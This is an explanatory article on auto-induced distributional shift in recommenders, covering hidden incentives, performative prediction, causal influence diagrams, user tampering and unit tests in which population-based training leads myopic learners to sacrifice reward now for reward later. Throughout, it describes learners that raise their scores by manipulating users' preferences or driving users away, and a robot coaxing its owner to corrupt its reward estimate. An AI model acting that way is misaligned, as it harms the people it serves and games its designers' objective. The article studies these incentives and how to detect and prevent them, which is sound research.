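# How learning systems come to influence their users: auto-induced distributional shift in recommender training

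## How a recommender can score better by changing its users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular person, such as the next video or the top stories in a news feed. Most recommenders learn to choose from records of what people did with earlier recommendations. Those recommendations also affected the people, who may have developed new tastes or grown bored and left, so the recommender partly produces the data it will learn from next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). ADS is a change that a learner's own predictions or actions cause in the data it receives. It becomes a problem for designers when the change also raises the learner's score, because training favors whatever raises the score.

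### A recommender as a learner

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a learner that proposed videos on YouTube. The system records which videos it recommended to each user and how the user responded, such as by clicking or watching. A neural network condenses this history into a list of numbers, the user state. The system uses the state to compute a probability for each of the millions of videos in the catalog, and recommends some of the most probable ones. Its rule for choosing what to show next, based on what it has observed, is its *policy*. The user's response is converted into a number, the reward, and training adjusts the network to make choices with high reward more probable. YouTube collected new data every few hours, computed many updates, deployed the new policy and collected data again. *A Survey of Reinforcement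 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the policy, which supplied candidate videos, did not run the whole recommender.

Other feeds have the same basic design but differ in the details. The social network X released the code of its main feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* describes a model that scores posts using a user's history and the probabilities of various actions. According to Social Media Today, that history consists of the last 128 posts the user engaged with. Because the history is so short, posts the feed recently showed a user can make up much of the evidence about that user's interests.

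A great deal depends on how far ahead the reward reaches. A *myopic* learner is meant to optimize only the immediate response: will this person click on this item now? A *long-horizon* learner also counts later rewards, usually as a discounted sum,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the myopic case. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, use $\gamma = 0.9$ for a music recommender, so a "like" ten tracks from now counts for about a third of a "like" now. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that maximize such sums from feedback on the learner's actions. Its one-step version, the contextual bandit,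 treats each arriving user as a draw from a pool that earlier recommendations did not touch. Nothing in that formulation represents today's choice altering tomorrow's user.

Myopic training has long been the norm. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that practical recommenders largely predicted the user's immediate response, and Matveev and colleagues still describe the usual training of large retrieval models as myopic. Looking further ahead can be useful because a system might give up a likely click to find out what else a person enjoys, or to leave them more satisfied. When Ie and colleagues tried a long-horizon method on the YouTube homepage, engagement rose compared with the myopic system.

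Pinterest now uses an intermediate approach. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ideal objective of maximizing expected future return visits, given the policy and the *user dynamics*, meaning how users' preferences and behavior change in response to what they see. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers reward behavior within a session that predicts them, such as saves and downloads further along the trail of images that a recommendation opens. They also count very brief looks at an image against it. These signals can go into an ordinary supervised ranking model, so a system can favor items for their later effects without using reinforcement learning.

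A recommender can also use reinforcement learning without optimizing long-term reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained with reinforcement learning that handles a quarter of the queries on the Chinese video app Kuaishou and its Lite version, and that raised time spent in the two apps by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. Matveev and colleagues object that its training aligns the policy with a separate reward model and does not optimize long-term reward. What the reward contains, rather than the name of the algorithm, determines whether a system is long-horizon in the sense that matters here.

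### Two routes to a better score

Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts what people will click. Krueger and colleagues point out that it can raise its score by predicting its users better, or by changing the distribution of users so that they are easier to predict.

A hypothetical news service has 100 readers, each of whom picks one of two stories every morning. Fifty are partisans, whose picks the service predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other fifty are moderates, whose picks it predicts correctly 60% of the time.

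| What changes | Readers | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 45 + 30 = 75 | 75% |
| The service learns to predict moderates 70% of the time | 100 | 45 + 35 = 80 | 80% |
| Forty moderates leave | 60 | 45 + 6 = 51 | 85% |
| Thirty moderates come to choose as partisans do | 100 | 72 + 12 = 84 | 84% |

Accuracy rises more when most of the moderates leave than when the recommender learns to predict them better. This depends on the metric, though. If the operator counts correct predictions instead of measuring their rate, losing forty readers lowers the score from 75 to 51, while converting thirty of them still raises it.

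Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, state the general form. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the thing they predict. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a replacement, and $D(\theta)$ the data that arises once $\theta$ is in use. The expected error of the replacement after deployment is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

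The first term on the right is the replacement's error on today's users, and they call lowering it *learning*. The bracket is the change in error caused by users' response to the new model, and pushing it below zero is *steering*. In the news example, predicting moderates better is pure learning because error falls from 25% to 20% while the bracket stays at zero. If a model predicts no better than the old one but drives forty moderates away, the first term stays at 25% and the bracket is minus ten points.

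The equation is a tautology, as they say, but it is useful because an operator who measures only the left-hand side cannot tell which term changed. Similarly, the published totals for YouTube and Kuaishou don't show whether engagement rose because users received better recommendations, because they became people who watch more, or both. Steering users may also improve performance even when predictions are already accurate on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs simple cases in which predictions match outcomes exactly on average but explain none of the variation, and a predictor that steered the population would perform better.

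### A different audience, or an audience that differs

The last two rows of the table are different kinds of shift. If $x$ describes a user and the context, and $y$ the response, then the data follow a joint distribution

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in who the users are, $P(x)$. *Concept shift* is a change in how given users respond, $P(y \mid x)$. Krueger and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. This changes the audience without changing any reader's mind, and it can appear as an improvement in the recommender's performance. Concept shift happens when the outlet keeps its readers and changes them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a false story once rate it as more accurate the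 next time, and so are presumably more likely to click on similar stories. Such a change over time in what a user values or chooses is a *preference shift*, and it is *induced* if the system's policy caused it.

In real systems, whether a change in a user's tastes counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the input $x$ includes. YouTube and X include a user's recent clicks in $x$, so a change in tastes appears partly as a change in $x$, which is covariate shift.

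Audiences also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on scaling up industrial recommendation models, lists new users, new items and changes in what the platform exposes as causes of shift in $P(x)$, and evolving interests as a cause of shift in $P(y \mid x)$. Only shift caused by the system's own choices is ADS. When a crash predictor trained on summer driving is used in snow, the distributional shift is not ADS, because the predictor did not cause the snow. Showing that a platform changed its users therefore requires an estimate of how the same users would have developed under another policy, which a record of drift does not contain.

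### When the shift is harmless or wanted

A car's collision warning system predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the crash does not happen. The system has changed its own data and made its prediction false, as its makers intended. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that traffic forecasts can defeat themselves in a similar way, because drivers flock to the road that was predicted to be empty. Recommendations tend to have the opposite effect, because showing an item prominently makes the predicted click more likely.

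Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the designers' goal. The warning system was meant to reduce collisions, so a shift toward fewer collisions serves its goal. The news service was meant to predict the interests of its existing readers. Replacing them with readers whose interests are easier to predict is a form of cheating, even though the service's metric didn't rule it out.

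A learner can also cause harm without gaining anything. In one medical case, asthmatic patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and relaxed their treatment, the patients' outcomes would get worse, which would change the data and make the predictions less accurate.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

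Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that people easily run together when they talk about what a recommender has an incentive to do:

- The incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner would come to perform the behavior, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner does in fact perform the behavior.

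The test set is a familiar example of a hidden incentive in machine learning. Engineers use it to grade a model, so the model would score better by fitting it. They hide this incentive by keeping the test examples out of training.

Suppose an inflammatory front page lowers the news service's accuracy by two points on the day it runs but raises it by ten points later, once the moderates have left. The incentive to run the page is present whatever the algorithm. A learner whose training truly depends only on same-day accuracy will learn to avoid the page. A long-horizon learner's objective includes the later gain, so the incentive is revealed. Even then, the learner may not pursue it, because it may be too hard to work out from the data which stories drive people away, or because another strategy may score better.

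The distinction makes good behavior harder to interpret. A recommender that leaves its users alone may have no incentive to change them, or it may have one that its training hides. In the second case, a seemingly harmless change to the training method can cause the recommender to start changing its users. Krueger and colleagues produced this effect in small tests by adding *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best.

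Hiding the incentive to change users doesn't prevent a recommender from changing them. A myopic recommender can still do so as a side effect of pursuing today's clicks, though it isn't rewarded for the change. Having no incentive to change users also differs from having an incentive to keep them as they are. A news service with the second incentive would do better by withholding a good argument from a reader it might persuade. Krueger and colleagues therefore often prefer that a system simply have no incentive to change users, which leaves people room to change their minds in response to evidence.

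### How the claim arose

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome.

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, applied a version of it to social networks. They described choosing what to show as a reinforcement learning problem and argued that a "curator algorithm" with rich data and quick feedback could learn to manipulate people without the operator intending it. In one imagined case, a feed disturbs a student's sleep over weeks because tired students buy energy drinks. The paper reported no experiment with users and argued by analogy, most vividly with a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner,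 which its makers had not taught it to do.

Two years later the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the claim to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the book's broader thesis is that no one can write down a complete and correctly weighted list of what people want, so a machine that optimizes any such list will go wrong. One of Russell's examples was social media algorithms that maximize clicks. He wrote, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push users toward extremes.

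Russell's argument is weakest where he presents this as already happening. A 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguished changing what someone wants from telling them about a channel they hadn't come across. A further difficulty is that many click-maximizing systems were myopic, and a myopic learner would ordinarily get no credit for a change in users that increases clicks only later.

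Krueger's group set out to test whether the word "ordinarily" is justified here. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already argued in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that an extra layer of learning on top of a recommender's training could create a hidden incentive to shift the data. Bova (2019), presenting that paper in Cambridge, gave the example of an agent that predicts when someone wants coffee. It learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, and then learns to wake them up when they try to sleep in. The 2020 paper added the term ADS, the distinction between hidden and revealed incentives, and a fuller set of experiments. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treated the incentive as a direct consequence of long-horizon training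 and asked designers to estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before deploying it.

Researchers have since focused on three questions. The first is whether learners actually score better by changing their users, in simulation and with real people. The second is whether designers can measure this influence and prevent the harmful part of it. The third is whether a system needs a model of how its users change to exploit those changes, or can learn the same policy by trial and error.

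## What theory says about when influencing users pays

Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on whether its choices can affect its reward through the users' opinions, and on how much reward this yields compared with showing people what they already like. Causal influence diagrams address the first question, and performative prediction addresses the second.

### Drawing the incentive

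Decision analysts have long drawn influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used them to work out what a machine learning system stands to gain by observing or influencing parts of its environment. A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- A *decision node* is something the system chooses, such as which posts to show.
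- A *utility node* is a quantity the system tries to maximize, such as clicks.
- A *chance node* is anything else that varies, such as a user's opinion.

An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node marks information available for that decision. Arrows cannot form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

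Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined an *instrumental control incentive* on such diagrams. Roughly, the system has this incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its reward by way of that variable. To make this exact, they imagine a decision $d$ that acts on the variable $X$ and on nothing else. If $X$ is a user's opinion, they ask how many clicks the usual posts would get from a user who held the opinion that $d$ would have produced. Write $U_{X_d}$ for that number, $U$ for the ordinary number of clicks and $\text{pa}$ for what the system knows. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

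$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{pa}].$$

They proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Their recommender example allows an incentive to influence the user's opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. It allows no such incentive for the user's original opinion, because no path leads there from the system's decision, though the system might score higher if it could choose that opinion. The criterion also excludes side effects. If a feed made people tired and tiredness had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to tire them, even if every optimal policy did so.

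### From a recommendation to an opinion to a later click

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) applied the test to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. They begin with the usual description of such a system, in which the state $S_t$ is a record of the user's recent behavior, such as clicks in several categories over the last hour, six hours and day. Given $S_t$, the system takes an action $A_t$, the next recommendation. The user's response turns $S_t$ into $S_{t+1}$, and comparing the two states gives the reward $R_t$, such as one point for a new click.

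In a diagram of this description, every path from action to reward runs only through the click record, as in $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t$. Designers want the system to use these paths, because recommending things people like is one way to add clicks to the record.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to show why the diagram needs another node, $O_t$, for the opinions and interests that the record doesn't capture. Both have just joined a platform, received the same three articles about student politics, and clicked on all of them, so their recorded states are identical. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click on it, but neither the record nor the recommendation explains the difference.

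This node has an arrow to $S_{t+1}$, because Alice's interests affect whether she clicks. It also receives an arrow from the previous action, because what people read may change their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans leave open how reading does this, and the arrow marks only that it can. The two arrows create a new path:

$$A_t \to O_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}.$$

Today's article changes the reader's opinions, the new opinions make a click on tomorrow's article more likely, and the system is rewarded for that click. The diagram now allows an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions.

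The reward at the end of this path arrives one step after the recommendation that led to it, so a myopic learner, which counts only $R_t$, has no incentive here to change opinions. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a myopic training method, proves a general version of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action carries control incentives over all later states and rewards, but under the myopic method it carries them only over the state and rewards that immediately follow.

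How much protection myopia gives depends on what counts as one action. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends a series of posts and tries to maximize clicks. If one action covers the whole series, the early posts can stir up strong emotions that make clicks on the later ones more likely. The change in the user's opinions and the clicks that result then both fall within a single action, so even a myopic learner has an incentive to influence the user.

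### What a path leaves open

A path shows that influencing users could benefit the system for some choice of numbers, but not that it does with the actual ones. Suppose a news app will show a reader 20 articles, and the reader clicks on half of those that match their views. The app could instead open with five provocative articles that the reader won't click on but that make them keener on their own side's articles.

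Without the provocation, the expected number of clicks is 10. If the provocation raises the click rate on the remaining 15 articles to 80%, the expected number rises to 12. If it raises the rate only to 60%, the expected number falls to 9. The diagram is the same in both cases, even though influencing the reader increases expected clicks only in the first.

The discount factor can also reverse which strategy is better. With the value of 0.9 that Matveev and colleagues used for music, provocation yields 3.75 discounted clicks, compared with 4.39 without it, even when it raises the click rate to 80%. This is because the app loses clicks at first and gains them only later.

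Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. A strategy that increases total reward may also be hard to learn. An app that tries provocative articles one at a time may record only lost clicks, because the gain appears after several in a row.

A path in a diagram also does not show why a system behaves as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, from intentions, which concern the reasons an agent chose its policy. Both have the same graphical criteria, so a diagram alone is not enough to tell them apart.

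### Two definitions of user tampering

*User tampering* means influencing a user's preferences as a means to later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans define separately what it takes for tampering to be possible and for a system to do it:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden opinions and would raise its expected reward by doing so.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

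In the news example without discounting, tampering is learnable if the click rate rises to 80% but not if it rises to 60%. "Learnable" is closest to what Krueger and colleagues call an incentive that is present, and doesn't mean that a particular algorithm would learn to tamper. "Exploits" is closest to an incentive that the learner pursues. Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a simple learner on simulated users and concluded that it exploited tampering.

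The definition of exploiting compares two training runs, so it can be applied without looking inside the system. A researcher with a simulator could train the same algorithm with and without the effect of recommendations on people, then compare the policies. This is impossible on a working platform, because no one can switch that effect off.

The definition is also broad. Suppose that people who hear a lot of swing tend to develop a taste for bebop. A myopic recommender that has learned this pattern will suggest bebop to heavy swing listeners, and it would not have learned to do so if tastes never responded to recommendations. It therefore counts as exploiting user tampering, although its training did not reward it for changing anyone's taste. A system that deliberately starts listeners on easier music to broaden their taste also counts, though many of them might welcome this.

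### Tampering with the environment, not the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that manipulating users is not a way of tampering with the reward function, even though users' clicks determine the reward.

In reward-function tampering, the reward depends on parameters that represent what the designers intended. The agent's actions don't change the intended values of these parameters, but the agent has only an estimate of them. Because its reward is based on that estimate, it can gain by corrupting it. For example, a cleaning robot that learns its owner's wishes from conversation might coax the owner into saying that dust doesn't matter.

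When a recommender changes its users, its reward function stays the same. A click still earns one point, but users click more often. How often they click is part of the environment, which the *transition function* describes by giving the probability of each next state. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as transition tampering. The recommender changes the user's actual opinions, whereas the cleaning robot changes only its estimate of what its designers intended.

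The distinction matters because several remedies for reward-function tampering don't carry over to recommenders. Three of them (time-inconsistency-considering, direct-learning and counterfactual agents) assume that the hidden parameters don't affect the states the agent sees next. In a recommender, this would mean that users' opinions don't affect their clicks. Any state that records how earlier recommendations performed violates the assumption, but without such a record, reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from.

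A fourth remedy, the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, could work in principle. Designers would first model a user's current preferences, then reward the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks that occur, so changing the user would not increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues had suggested this for recommenders but warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on. They proposed training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

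Kasirzadeh and Evans object that no one yet knows how to learn a sufficiently detailed model of a person's preferences, or how to update it as the person changes. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, a system tied to the old model will withhold political articles from them. Updating the model safely requires a way to tell natural changes from those the system induced. Path-specific objectives, which also start from these diagrams, train a system to ignore chosen paths to its reward.

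### Putting numbers on the response

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of performative prediction with a paper of that name. They call a deployed model's expected error on the data it gives rise to its *performative risk*. In the notation used earlier, where $D(\theta)$ is the data that arises once model $\theta$ is in use, this is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

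A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every candidate judged on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

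Suppose a system predicts that users will click on a video with probability $q$, and displays the video more prominently the higher $q$ is. As a result, the true probability becomes

$$p = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

If users click with probability $p$ and the system predicts $q$, the system's score is its expected squared error, $p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$, where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. The first term measures how unpredictable the users are, and the second measures the system's error about the click probability.

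| Prediction $q$ | Resulting click probability $p$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Suppose the system starts at $q = 0.2$. Then 26% of users click, so retraining moves the prediction to 0.26. The click rate rises to 30.8%, and the next model predicts 0.308. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, where the prediction is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it.

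This stable point has the highest error in the table. The system predicts the click probability exactly, but each user's click is as unpredictable as a coin toss. At $q = 1$ the prediction is wrong, since the click probability is 0.9, but the error is only 0.10 because nearly everyone clicks. Predicting 0 gives the same error, because nearly everyone then ignores the video. Scoring the system on accuracy therefore favors neither extreme, though an operator who earns money from clicks would have reason to prefer $q = 1$.

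### Stopping at the stable point or moving past it

A learner stops at 0.5 if it treats the data as fixed. The rate at which performative risk changes as $q$ rises has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\text{PR}}{dq} = 2(q - p) + 0.8(1 - 2q).$$

The term $2(q-p)$ is the change in error on current data, and $0.8(1-2q)$ is the change due to the users' response. At $q = 0.6$ these are $+0.04$ and $-0.16$. Ordinary retraining uses only the $+0.04$, so it lowers $q$ toward 0.5. A learner that also takes the response into account uses the total, $-0.12$, so it keeps raising $q$ until $q$ reaches 1.

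Even a system that starts at $q = 1$ will move away from that prediction if it retrains in the ordinary way. Because 90% of users click, retraining changes the prediction to 0.9, which lowers the error on the existing data from 0.10 to 0.09. But the lower prediction leads to a less prominent display, which reduces the click rate to 82% and raises the error after deployment to 0.154. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, learning reduced the error by 0.01 and steering increased it by 0.064.

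To reach the optimum, a learner needs some information about how its choices change the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes estimating how the data depend on the model, then choosing the model that would do best if that estimate were correct. Performative gradient descent, one of the methods that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews, estimates the slope of performative risk directly.

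It could also compare deployments. Suppose engineers try $q = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$ on separate groups of users and wait for both groups to respond. The errors are 0.244 and 0.226, so they keep 0.7. Repeating the comparison with higher values leads them to $q = 1$, even if none of them has thought about changing users.

Without comparing models on the data each would produce, the system's own data do not show that a better model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers for this reason. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone can check whether a model is stable using the data it produces, but certifying that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model in this way.

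### How strong the response must be

Extreme predictions reduce the error only if users respond strongly enough. Suppose the click probability is $0.3 + 0.4q$ instead. Retraining still settles at 0.5 with an error of 0.25, but predicting 1 now gives an error of 0.30. Users respond too weakly to become predictable, so the system's error is lowest when it predicts them accurately.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the response is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss, the function that measures error. For squared error in this example, the slope of the response must be below 1. Miller and colleagues found a second threshold at half that value. Performative risk is convex below this threshold, under a further condition that holds here, which means it has a single valley. Above the threshold, the stable point can be the worst choice available, even with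 a well-behaved loss. In this example, a slope of 0.8 lies between the two thresholds, and retraining reliably converges to the point with the highest error. A slope of 0.4 lies below both, so retraining converges and performative risk is convex.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, honest probabilities score best when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases where an honest, self-fulfilling prediction exists but a different prediction scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never the honest one.

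### Recent results on where retraining leads

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect ordinary retraining to converge instead of escalating. It assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model's own prediction and partly on a *stable signal* that the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality. In the worked example, the signal is 0.1 and 0.8 times the prediction feeds back into the outcome, so retraining converges to a prediction of $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. For a video with half the signal and the same feedback, the prediction converges to 0.25. Feedback inflates both predictions fivefold but preserves their order. Hardt proves that, with a suitable penalty on large predictions or a rescaling after each round, retraining recovers the direction of the signal however strong the feedback is.

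This is less reassuring when some items respond more to promotion than others. A video with a signal of 0.12 and feedback of 0.7 ends at 0.40, while a worse video with stronger feedback ends at 0.50. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences and shows that the result no longer has to follow the direction of the signal. A feed that changes what its users like may also change the signal.

Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. The predictions rise from 0.2 to 0.26 and then to 0.308, and the ratio of the second increase to the first, 0.048/0.06 = 0.8, measures the feedback. An operator could use this ratio to monitor how strongly predictions influence users, and a learner could use it to steer users. The method fails if users are also changing for other reasons, because the ratio then mixes the two effects.

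Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. Their result covers *no-regret* learners, whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. Gradient descent and retraining on all past data can both have this property. They prove that choosing at random among the models such a learner has deployed gives a mixture that becomes performatively stable over time. Randomizing is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction exceeds one half and 1 otherwise, retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

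The hindsight comparison uses only the data that the deployed models produced, not the data that another model would have produced. The theorem therefore explains why common learners tend toward stable points, but it doesn't imply that they find the most profitable way to steer users. The system can still influence users at a stable point. In the worked example, 50% of users click there, while 10% would click if the system predicted 0.

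Performative prediction in its basic form also has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. But people remember, and they may resist being influenced. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who can limit how often they click. A user who always clicks drifts significantly from their initial opinion. One who clicks less and less can keep that opinion, but eventually stops clicking. A user who adjusts their clicking to the amount of drift can do better than both if they care enough about keeping their opinion.

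*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this approach to social networks and cites surveys in which people strategically choose what to consume. Its argument that users should hold back assumes that opinions return to a baseline once exposure falls, so the tactic would work less well against lasting changes. A recommender that influences users also loses the clicks that wary users withhold. Neither the arrow from action to opinion nor a fixed response such as $0.1 + 0.8q$ includes this loss.

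## Small tests of which learning algorithms act on the incentive

A causal diagram can show that a learner would gain by changing its users, but whether it learns to do so also depends on how engineers train it. Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect of the training algorithm with two "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks on one piece of behavior. The tests contain no users or recommendations. In each, a learner can accept a worse result now to make its next step easier, much as a recommender might give up a click today to have more predictable users tomorrow. A supposedly myopic learner passes only if it ignores this opportunity.

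The tests are small so that the opportunity is easy to find. A learner whose training reveals the incentive should therefore act on it.

### A prediction that pays off one step later

In the first test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state. The variance is $\sigma^2$ in the noisy state and 0 in the quiet state, where $y_1$ is always 0. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is the mean, $(0, 0)$, in either state.

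The learner's own prediction for $y_2$ sets the next state. If that prediction, $\hat{y}_2$, is above 0.5, the next step is quiet. Otherwise it is noisy. The expected squared error on the second number is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y_2 - \hat{y}_2)^2] = 1 + \hat{y}_2^2,$$

so a prediction just above 0.5 costs about 0.25 more than an honest prediction of 0. In return, it removes an expected error of $\sigma^2$ on the first number one step later. The sacrifice therefore pays whenever $\sigma^2$ is larger than about 0.25. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learner that always predicts $(0, 0)$ has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25.

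Ordinary gradient descent cannot find this. It adjusts $\hat{y}_2$ using the slope of the current error, $2(\hat{y}_2 - y_2)$, which on average pulls the prediction toward 0. The benefit appears a step later, in the error on a different number, so it is not part of the gradient for $\hat{y}_2$. In terms of performative prediction, $(0, 0)$ is stable, but a prediction just above 0.5 has a lower performative risk.

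### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second unit test, the agent's own previous action, which it cannot observe, takes the place of the other player. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
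|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that cooperates a share $c$ of the time averages $-(1-c)/2$ per round, which ranges from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the designers want a myopic agent, which should defect to get the extra 1/2 in immediate reward.

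Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0. REINFORCE is a gradient method that makes actions more probable according to the reward that followed them. Past cooperation adds 1 to the reward whichever action the agent takes now, so on average it favors neither action. Defecting adds an extra 1/2, so the agents learned to defect. The ordinary gradient learners in the prediction test also passed.

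The researchers also varied how much immediate reward a learner lost by cooperating. If cooperating doesn't reduce immediate reward, or increases it, a learner may cooperate for reasons unrelated to the future. These versions helped to distinguish a systematic tendency to pursue later rewards from randomness and poor optimization.

### Adding population-based training

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT). PBT is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop of optimization adjusts an inner one. In these tests it worked as follows:

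1. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for an interval of $T$ steps.
2. The outer loop ranks them by their performance on the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. It randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a learner's parameters, and the next interval begins.

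Engineers can use PBT only to tune those settings, but step 3 also copies the learned parameters. The outer loop can therefore select directly for a behavior many times in a single training run.

Although the performance metric stayed the same, learners in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying often failed both tests. Populations in the second test ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that happens to invest in the future, which copying then preserves and multiplies. Inner training pulls learners back toward the myopic choice, and shorter intervals allow more rounds of copying for the same amount of inner training.

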